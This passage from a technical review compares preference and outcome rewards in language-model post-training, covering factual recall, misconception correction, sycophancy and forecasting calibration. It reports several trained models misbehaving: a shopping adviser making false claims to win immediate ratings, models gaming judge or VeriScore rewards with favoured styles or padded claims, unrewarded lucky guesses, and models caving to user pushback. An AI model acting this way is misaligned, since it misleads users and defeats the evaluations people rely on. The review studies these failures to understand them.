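Some of the improvement in these experiments may not come from checking answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, the training must have brought out something Qwen could already do.

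The model may have memorized the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but never for problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

Format is another possible reason. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the key. This looser rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so some of its apparent errors were failures to present the answer in the expected format. They attribute part of the gain from short training runs to better presentation.

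A higher benchmark score for a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that outcome training corrected a false belief. Experiments need a control without informative rewards or, as in the Python experiment, without corrective tasks.

### Problems that become solvable

An average score can hide new abilities if the model loses others at the same time. Chen and colleagues looked for new abilities by tracking individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems from three other benchmarks. After two training passes, the model solved 70 of them at least once.

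Many of these gains could be luck. If a problem's success rate has not changed, a single right answer in 512 attempts is as likely to come in the second 256 as in the first. With five right answers, the probability that all of them come in the second 256 falls to about 3%, but only three of the 70 problems had five or more, and only 27 had two or more. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems but no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model could solve. Before training, it had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times each, so the losses are better established than the gains.

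The researchers attribute the losses to training on problems the model could already solve. One right answer in eight samples suggests a success rate of around 12.5%, so 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions. When the researchers trained only on problems with no right answer in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks.

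Their method is an exception to the rule that training needs a success, because it gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. A group of eight failures therefore still made those eight answers less likely, whereas GRPO would have done nothing with the same group. Such a penalty could work well against a misconception on a yes-or-no question, where making one answer less likely makes the other more likely. On an open question, the model could replace the myth with a different falsehood.

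Wang and colleagues give stronger evidence of new abilities, and a simple explanation for them. They invented four algebraic systems, so the models could not have seen the problems before. In one system, a model adds forward and backward journeys whose lengths are written in a coded base-7 notation. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks the models had failed on all 128 attempts, they solved 22.6% on at least one attempt in eight after training. On those tasks, the average success rate rose to about 60%.

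This happens because improvements at each step multiply. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it gets all five right in $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of attempts. Raising each step to 70% brings that to about 17%. At the original rate, 128 attempts would all fail 73% of the time, so the model could probably already solve some of the "unsolvable" tasks, but only very rarely.

Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because the model can now solve the task within a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues ask whether the base model could already produce a correct solution. Both can be right about the same model, since training may turn a very rare correct solution into one that appears within a practical number of attempts.

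Because the steps' success rates multiply, a false belief that affects one step also limits how much the model gains from improving at the others. If one step requires the true rounding rule and the model applies it 0.1% of the time, perfecting every other step still leaves the model completing the whole chain correctly only 0.1% of the time. To raise that rate, training has to improve the step that involves the belief. In the algebra experiment, Llama and Gemma also got worse at some operations that they had previously performed well.

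Bangera and Gupta looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B over 13 stages of RLVR on school mathematics. They inserted three kinds of arithmetic mistake into the model's reasoning and, at each stage, trained probes to detect them. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe for one kind of mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, and scores for the other two varied just as little. Another probe, used to distinguish early from late stages, scored 0.93 on activity at the final answer but close to chance on activity at the reasoning steps.

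For this small model, training seems to have changed how it answers more than how it represents arithmetic mistakes. The result does not show that beliefs stay the same, because the model does not believe the inserted mistakes. Most of the model's ability to detect mistakes could also have changed before the first measurement.

### Recalling facts under a correctness reward

Popular misconceptions usually concern facts, which a model has to recall more than work out. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR improves recall. They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer short factual questions without writing out any reasoning. A larger model compared each answer with the answer key and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training, so memorising the training answers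 could not raise the score.

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| GRPO with correctness rewards | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

Direct preference optimisation performed weakly in this comparison, but it learned from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO kept sampling new answers from the model as it changed. The result mainly supports combining fresh sampling with both rewards and penalties, and does not show that human preferences teach facts badly.

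Most of the gain came from facts that the models already gave occasionally. Yang and colleagues took the questions that a model first got wrong and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples drawn before training. Training corrected about 84% of the answers when the right one had appeared at least 65 times, about 52% when it had appeared 9–16 times, and still 6–13% when it had never appeared. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but with 256 attempts the model performed similarly before and after training. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly helps models recall facts they already hold and does not add new ones.

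The hardest training questions helped most. Questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data, on average. An equal number of easy questions produced 31%. Rewards on the hard questions started very low and rose steadily, because some right answers turned up over many rounds of sampling. No method helped much on SimpleQA, a set of questions of which the models answered only 4–5% correctly.

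In mathematics, hard questions had the opposite effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model learned least from problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and that leaving them out gave better results than training on everything. When the model did get one right, it had sometimes taken a shortcut. In one case it answered a geometry problem with "40", showed no working, and received the full reward. Such lucky guesses may be rarer in factual recall, where there are many possible answers and no reasoning to skip.

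Reasoning can help with recall too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and let it think before answering. The reward was 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for an answer that contained the correct one, with a penalty of 0.1 for badly formatted output. The evaluation was looser and ignored extra words around the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

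Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, which means much of that improvement came from giving the answer in the right form. The reasoning did not clearly improve. The trained model often just named the right answer earlier, and Ma and Hewitt remark that it sometimes seems to guess better after a little thought.

Neither study separated misconceptions from other errors. In the direct-recall experiment, taking the most common of 32 answers helped the untrained models only slightly, so many of their mistakes were probably not random. Some may have come from popular falsehoods and others from confusing similar names, and training may affect the two kinds differently.

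### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, a guess that is right with probability $p$ gets $p$ on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so guessing is never worse. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one right answer, four wrong answers and three "I don't know" responses. GRPO gives the seven responses that got 0 the same negative advantage, so it discourages admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly.

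Kalai and colleagues, who proved that pretraining produces errors even from flawless text, argue that benchmarks encourage guessing in the same way. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

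Penalising wrong answers also helps with misconceptions, because training can then make a false answer less likely before the model has ever given the correct one. Suppose a model answers the same question eight times, repeating a myth seven times and saying "I don't know" once. If correct answers earn a point and all others earn 0, all eight score the same and training changes nothing. If a false answer loses a point, "I don't know" scores above the average and becomes more likely. The model then repeats the myth less often, although it has not learned the truth, and the method works only if the model sometimes says "I don't know".

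*TruthRL* (2025) used this kind of reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false one. It produced fewer false answers than a right-or-wrong reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues instead had the model state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, with every answer. The reward was

$$c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's stated confidence then matched its accuracy better, with no loss of accuracy. Under this reward, repeating a myth with full confidence costs a point, while repeating it with no confidence costs nothing. A model could therefore learn to doubt a myth without learning the correct answer. Neither experiment tested popular misconceptions separately.

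Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) warn in *PretrainRL* that models trained to admit ignorance may do so too often, and that this hides factual errors without correcting them.

### Ways to supply the missing success

**More samples.** For a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, a model with success rate $p$ needs about $3/p$ samples, which is 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. Developers can use fewer samples by drawing extra ones only for questions that keep failing, but these are hard to identify from small groups of samples. Chen and colleagues calculate that a question with a 5% success rate produces no correct answer in 66% of groups of eight, 44% of groups of 16 and 19% of groups of 32. More samples also produce more answers that are correct by luck despite bad reasoning, which can do harm in mathematics.

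**Hints.** A hint can make a rare answer common enough to reinforce. In the Countdown experiment, Zhou and Li found that the trained model had mostly stopped trying certain first moves. It completed solutions beginning with these moves only 1.8% of the time, but the rate rose to 21.2% when they supplied the first number and operation, as in "Let me try: 4 *". The model could still carry out much of the solution but no longer started it. A similar hint might make a model consider the alternative to a myth. But somebody has to know which alternative to suggest, and the model must eventually give the answer without the hint.

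**Demonstrations.** Developers can also train the model directly on the right answer, even if it has never produced that answer. Liu and colleagues address errors that arise when the training text mentions some facts far more often than others. For example, if the text describes one brand's shoes as red a thousand times as often as it describes another's as blue, a model may learn to call all shoes red. Liu and colleagues collect the model's most likely wrong answers, train it to prefer the correct answers over these, and add ordinary next-word training on the correct answers.

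On PopQA, which includes many questions on obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.1% to 37.7% after next-word training on demonstrations combined with preference training. Next-word training alone raised it to 30.0%. Preference training alone lowered it to 9.7%, although it raised accuracy on a second dataset from 20.7% to 33.8%. When a model is very unlikely to give the correct answer, preference training can widen the gap between the correct answer and a false one just by making the false one less likely. Training on demonstrations also makes the correct answer more likely.

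Training on demonstrations may not help the model with other facts. In the recall experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model given supervised fine-tuning quickly learned the training answers but improved little on new questions. Developers could use demonstrations until the model occasionally gives the right answer, then use outcome training to make it do so reliably.

**Retrieval.** Giving the model a relevant document can immediately make the right answer likely, as WebGPT's gains on TruthfulQA suggest. But as with the training on updated library documentation, the model may go back to its old answer when the document is missing. To prevent this, developers could collect the right answers the model gives with the document and train it to give the same answers without the document. Like demonstrations, retrieval works only if the source is right where the model is wrong.

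## Comparisons of preference and outcome rewards on the same task

The best way to compare preference and outcome rewards is to train the same model on the same task, changing only the source of the reward. Few experiments come close to this, and they mostly count all false statements rather than track particular misconceptions.

### Rating advice before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping adviser on two kinds of rating. The adviser knows the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer cannot see the features and has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After they talk, the customer buys one of the products or nothing. A judge then picks the more satisfying service from two shops, either straight after the conversations or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

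The researchers also computed what the customer really gained, which they call true utility:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement}\\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if the product meets it}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest suitable product. In one test conversation, the customer wanted 8K resolution. Option A had it for \$1,860 and option C had it for \$1,438, so buying C would earn 1 and buying A about 0.77. Option B cost \$1,010, and its listing didn't include the resolution. The adviser trained on immediate ratings recommended B, claiming that it had 8K resolution and could play 3D films, although the adviser's own data showed that it couldn't play 3D films. The customer bought B. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended C.

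Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the result of the purchase and judged the service, so no people took part in the training. For each kind of advice, it produced 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the judge knew | Satisfaction | True utility |
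|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Conversation and result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Conversation and result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their utility below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility. The same difference appeared for advisers on restaurants and online courses.

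An immediate rating depends on $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U]$, the utility the customer expects given their belief $b$ about the product. The adviser can raise that expectation with a false claim. A hindsight rating instead depends on $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U]$, where $P$ is the prediction of a model that has not read the conversation. A false claim can still sell the product, but it cannot make the predicted result look better. This may be why even a poor simulation helped. When Llama-2-7B simulated the results itself, utility after reinforcement learning was still 0.12.

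Hindsight works best when consequences appear soon. Suppose each further step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step varies within a range $R$. Liang and colleagues show that a judge who stops watching after $N$ steps misjudges the difference between two advisers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A television's resolution is obvious on the first day, but the effects of medical or career advice can take years to appear.

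A judge that sees only part of the result can also leave some falsehoods uncorrected. The hindsight-trained adviser told a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only option A, at \$950, had them. Option B had them too, for \$770. The judge saw information only about the product the customer bought, so it had no reason to mark this answer down.

The experiment shows how much a judge gains from seeing a result, even a simulated one. It does not compare preferences with outcome rewards, because both versions used preferences as the training signal. The researchers could have rewarded another adviser directly with $U$, but they report no such run.

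### Effects beyond shopping

The correct features were in the adviser's prompt, so its false claims were not inherited errors. Tests on other subjects are more relevant. On a version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question, the adviser trained with hindsight was more accurate than the one trained on immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on factual questions from TrustLLM, where it scored 41% before training, 38% after training on immediate ratings and 52% after training with hindsight. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises invented answers to questions, the corresponding scores were 57%, 50% and 58%.

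Nearly all of the difference on HaluEval arises because training on the immediate ratings made the model worse. The TrustLLM result is a gain over the starting model. But the training was entirely about shopping, so it probably changed how readily the model made unsupported claims rather than teaching it new facts.

Real people gave similar results in the shopping task. In a study with 200 participants across ten shopping scenarios, each person talked to one of two Llama-3-8B advisers. Right after the conversation, participants rated the adviser trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of five and the other 3.69. Once they learned whether their product met the requirement, the first adviser's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with the first adviser and 0.43 with the second, and participants regretted 64% and 23% of their purchases, respectively.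 They chose among prepared questions and did not spend their own money, so the purchases were still simulated.

### Checking answers against web pages

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared rewards for factual accuracy. They selected real user requests to chatbots that called for checkable facts, and trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on them with GRPO, changing only the reward.

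The researchers' own reward is 1 if a larger model, Qwen3-32B, finds no contradictions between the whole answer and passages from web pages, and 0 otherwise. The second reward, VeriScore, is the share of the answer's individual claims that the passages support. For the third, an AI judge rates the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. The researchers also ran direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers with very different VeriScores.

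The table below shows the results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, such as biographies, the error rate is the share of claims that are false. For short questions, the error rate is the share of wrong answers when the model is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to rate general helpfulness. The last column averages ten tests of other abilities, including AlpacaEval.

| Training | Errors in long answers | Errors on short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
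|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| AI judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the AI judge's scores made long answers less accurate, including those of the smaller model, where errors rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. In one example that suggests why, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1. GRPO divides score differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if that is 0.5, the correction raises the answer's advantage by 0.2. With the binary check, a group in which half the answers pass has the same standard deviation, but the correction raises the score by 1 and the advantage by 2.

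The judge was at a disadvantage, though, because its instructions asked about overall quality. Chen and colleagues also tried a fairer version, in which the model that did the binary check rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 using the same passages. The trained model then learned to write in styles that this rater favoured. VeriScore had a related weakness, because a model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or by keeping to indisputable generalities. The drop on AlpacaEval suggests that this made answers less useful.

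The direct preference optimisation row is weak evidence about the effect of preferences themselves. The researchers made its preference pairs using the same factuality score as in the VeriScore run, but they collected the pairs once, before training, while GRPO kept sampling new answers. The same difference affected the earlier comparison on factual recall.

### Fewer false statements or fewer false beliefs

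The binary check mostly taught the model to leave out uncertain claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. When it answered, it was right 40% of the time, up from 22%.

When the researchers told the models to answer every PopQA question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The training therefore made the model better at recognising its doubtful answers without improving the answers themselves. The reward made this likely, because "I don't know" does not contradict any web page and scores the same as a correct answer. This helps users, but a model that says "I don't know" about a myth may still repeat it when told to answer, and a model that is confident in the myth is unlikely to say "I don't know".

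The check also depends on what people have written. If a web page repeats the myth, a correct answer contradicts the page and earns 0. The search may make this problem worse. The researchers searched for pages using the reference response to each request, which apparently came from an OpenAI model, and a mistaken response could lead to pages with the same mistake. The check also passes any claim that the passages do not cover.

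### Scores after each training stage

Some developers of open models publish scores for every stage of post-training. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these scores for four models from the Allen Institute for AI. The two Think models reason at length before answering, and the two Instruct models answer directly.

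| Model | PopQA after SFT, DPO and RL | AIME 2025 after SFT, DPO and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
| Think 32B | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
| Instruct 7B | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 |
| Instruct 32B | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |

In all four models, factual recall rose by four or five points during preference training and fell during reinforcement learning, while mathematics improved in both stages. When the developers trained the larger Think model for about three times as many steps, its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell further, to 30.9. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because repeated runs of the test typically differed by only 0.2 points.

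The two stages used different tasks, so comparing them does not establish that preference training teaches facts or that outcome rewards erode them. The reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with an AI judge supplying the reward for chat. The previous generation's reinforcement learning was narrower. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it used only mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and the 13-billion-parameter model then went through two more rounds on mathematics alone. The fall in PopQA scores may be the result of training heavily on tasks other than factual recall.

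The preferences did not come from human raters either, and many of the pairs ranked an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, above one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The scoring may matter too, because PopQA counts an answer as correct if it contains the right name, which favours answers that mention several names. Finally, each training stage starts from the model produced by the one before. The developers found that reinforcement learning generally worked better after DPO than straight after SFT, so part of the final gain comes from the two methods together.

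The published tests do not include TruthfulQA or any other set of questions about popular misconceptions. They include SimpleQA, but the models could search the web during that test, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would answer without searching.

### Preference pairs and giving in to users

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured a different kind of truthfulness after each training stage of the 7B Instruct model. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, challenged each answer with messages such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

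Hardly any of the training pairs contained this situation. Out of 260,000, a search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of these rewarded giving in. The cause seems to have been the choice of models that wrote the answers. Suppose every preferred answer comes from model $C$ and every rejected one from model $R$. Given two answers $y$ and $y'$, the probability that $y$ is the preferred one is

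$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')+p_C(y')\,p_R(y)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $r(y)=\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. Training on such pairs therefore rewards anything that $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not it improves the answer. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which corresponds to a reward of about 3.1 for giving in.

One experiment tested this by swapping the winners and losers in the preference pairs. Training on the original pairs of this kind gave a rate of 35%, and training on the swapped pairs gave 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models. Training to imitate only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase.

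Preference training slightly reduced the rate in Tülu 3, an earlier open model whose preference pairs came from many models and an AI judge. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. This increase is therefore not evidence that human raters reward agreement, or that preference training always makes models less truthful. The reinforcement learning stage did not fix the problem, but nothing suggests that its tasks challenged the model's correct answers.

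### When a score changes and the knowledge does not

A higher score after a training stage can also mean that the model has begun to use information it already had. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and trained probes on their internal activity. The probes distinguished true from false statements containing a negation almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

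Post-training had the opposite effect when the models had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. On average it made their answers worse, although the probes again separated the two groups well. In the two models with checkpoints from every stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference or outcome training. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant could therefore lead researchers to attribute the change to the wrong stage.

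### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would start every version from one model and teach it with the same tasks. Python's rounding rule would be a good first case. Running a program settles the answer, many programmers probably believe the school rule, and Chauhan and colleagues have already built 100 diagnostic items and 50 neighbour items for it. Their experiment lacks only the raters. Five versions would separate the effect of seeing the result from the effect of expressing it as a preference:

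| Version | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Human preference | Programmers choose between two predictions without running the program |
| AI preference | A language model makes the same choice |
| Informed preference | Programmers choose after seeing what the program printed |
| Outcome | The prediction earns 1 if it matches what the program printed |
| Control | As in the outcome version, but no task involves the belief |

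All five should use the same training algorithm, prompts and number of sampled answers, since comparing DPO with GRPO would make it hard to separate the effect of the training signal from that of the algorithm. The researchers could also save each model at several points in training and compare versions with the same KL divergence from the base model. Equal computing time is not quite enough, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary and a larger scale moves the model further from the base model.

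A script should write the tasks, because almost all the corrective "at most" tasks the model wrote for itself were one-sided. The training tasks should include both diagnostic and neighbour cases, with separate items held back for the test.

The raters need to be tested before they start, because their preferences should reduce the error only if most of them know Python's rule. Outcome training should reduce it whether or not they know the rule, provided the model sometimes gives the right answer. Ideally, the experiment would include several misconceptions, from ones that most raters share to ones that few do. It could then show how accurate raters must be before their preferences correct an error as well as outcome training does.

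For each version, the researchers should count true answers, answers that follow the false belief, and other mistakes, separately for diagnostic and neighbour items. They should run the test once with "I don't know" allowed and once without, to distinguish correcting the belief from declining to answer. Probes fitted before and after training could help show whether the model had represented the truth all along. The neighbour items are needed even when the training labels are correct. In one of Laubrock's experiments, training on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved a model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages.

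The comparison also needs repeated runs. If two versions were equally good, the version researchers predicted would win would still come out ahead in all of four paired runs with probability 1/16, and in all of five with probability 1/32. Chauhan and colleagues had four runs for their main comparison, so even winning all four would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. More runs would be feasible, since each of their rounds took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, and all 76 took about 25 hours.

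The human ratings would cost far more. One could collect them once and train a reward model on them, but as the model being trained changed, its answers would become less like those the raters had seen. Collecting new ratings in each round would avoid this. Extending the experiment to popular misconceptions would be harder still, because running a program can't show whether, for example, muscle turns into fat. The outcome version would need an answer key based on measurements that neither the raters nor the model's pretraining text had influenced.

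## Forecasts scored against events

When a model forecasts an event that has not happened yet, the outcome can later provide the correct answer, independently of raters and the model's pretraining text. If the question is whether a government will fall by June, no web page contains the answer, and the person who wrote the question doesn't know it either. A false belief can therefore lower the model's reward even when everyone involved shares it.

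### Why an honest forecast scores best

A forecaster gives a probability $p$ that an event will happen, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error $(p-y)^2$, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ reflects the event's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can reduce, but $(p-q)^2$ falls to zero when the forecast equals the true probability. If an event has a 60% chance, forecasting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, while forecasting 0.9 gives 0.24 + 0.09, or 0.33. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, because forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also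 proper and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

A reader may still prefer the forecast of 0.9, because it sounds as if the forecaster knows something. A single event will often confirm that preference. The event happens 60% of the time, and when it does, the bold forecast scores better than the honest forecast of 0.6 (0.01 against 0.16, where lower is better). Scoring reliably penalizes overconfidence only over many events. Over 20 independent events of this kind, the bold forecaster would have the better total only about 5% of the time.

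### Training on questions that have already resolved

Waiting for events would make training very slow, so developers mostly use past questions and show the model only news from before a chosen date. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on events, and added 100,000 automatically generated ones. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using the negative Brier score as the reward, and tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Market prices at the same moments were much more accurate, scoring 0.151.

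A larger model improved more with fewer training questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with the logarithmic score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger, had a Brier score of 0.211. The gain was large partly because the untrained model did hardly better than someone who always says 50%.

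In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster8B, on about 52,000 questions without answer options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model outputs an answer and a confidence level. On 302 later questions, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, though some larger models gave the right answer more often.

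They also compared three rewards. Rewarding only correctness made the stated confidence so unreliable that the model would have scored better by always stating zero. With a Brier-type reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with 5% confidence earned only about 0.1 points. Adding a full point for a correct answer cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the reward still favors stating it honestly.

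Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, also trained the model's search for evidence. During training, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, searched a dated news archive and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, most at several dates before they resolved. On 230 later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These scores add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so they can reach 2. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training on one date per event lowered the score only to 0.668.

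### How training can undo an honest scoring rule

All proper scoring rules favour the same forecast in theory, but they penalise mistakes differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, each with a different rule, and tested them on 965 other questions. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

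| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every rule helped. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between rules may be due to chance. The last version's weak calibration is easier to explain, because its reward hardly changes between forecasts far from 50%.

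How training uses the score can do more damage than the choice of scoring rule. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division makes models overconfident. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and half of a group's forecasts are 0.6 while the other half are 0.9. The 0.9 forecasts score 0.15 better if the event happens and 0.45 worse if it doesn't. They score 0.09 worse on average, so training should favour 0.6. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The 0.9 forecasts get an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, which averages +0.2. Training therefore favours 0.9 over 0.6, and then 0.99 over 0.9 for the same reason.

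Ye and colleagues generalise this to any number of outcomes. In large groups, and leaving out a small constant, standard GRPO steers the forecast for outcome $k$ towards

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

where $q_k$ is the true probability given the evidence and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores that the model's forecasts would get if $k$ happened. In the example, the target is 82% instead of 60%, and it rises further as the forecasts become bolder.

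In a simulation with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of sampled answers, pushed every forecast to the highest or lowest value allowed. The calibration error was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, so it would not have revealed the problem. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100% after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division. The training runs for OpenForecaster8B, *Future-as-Label*, *ALPHABET* and the comparison of scoring rules omitted the division.

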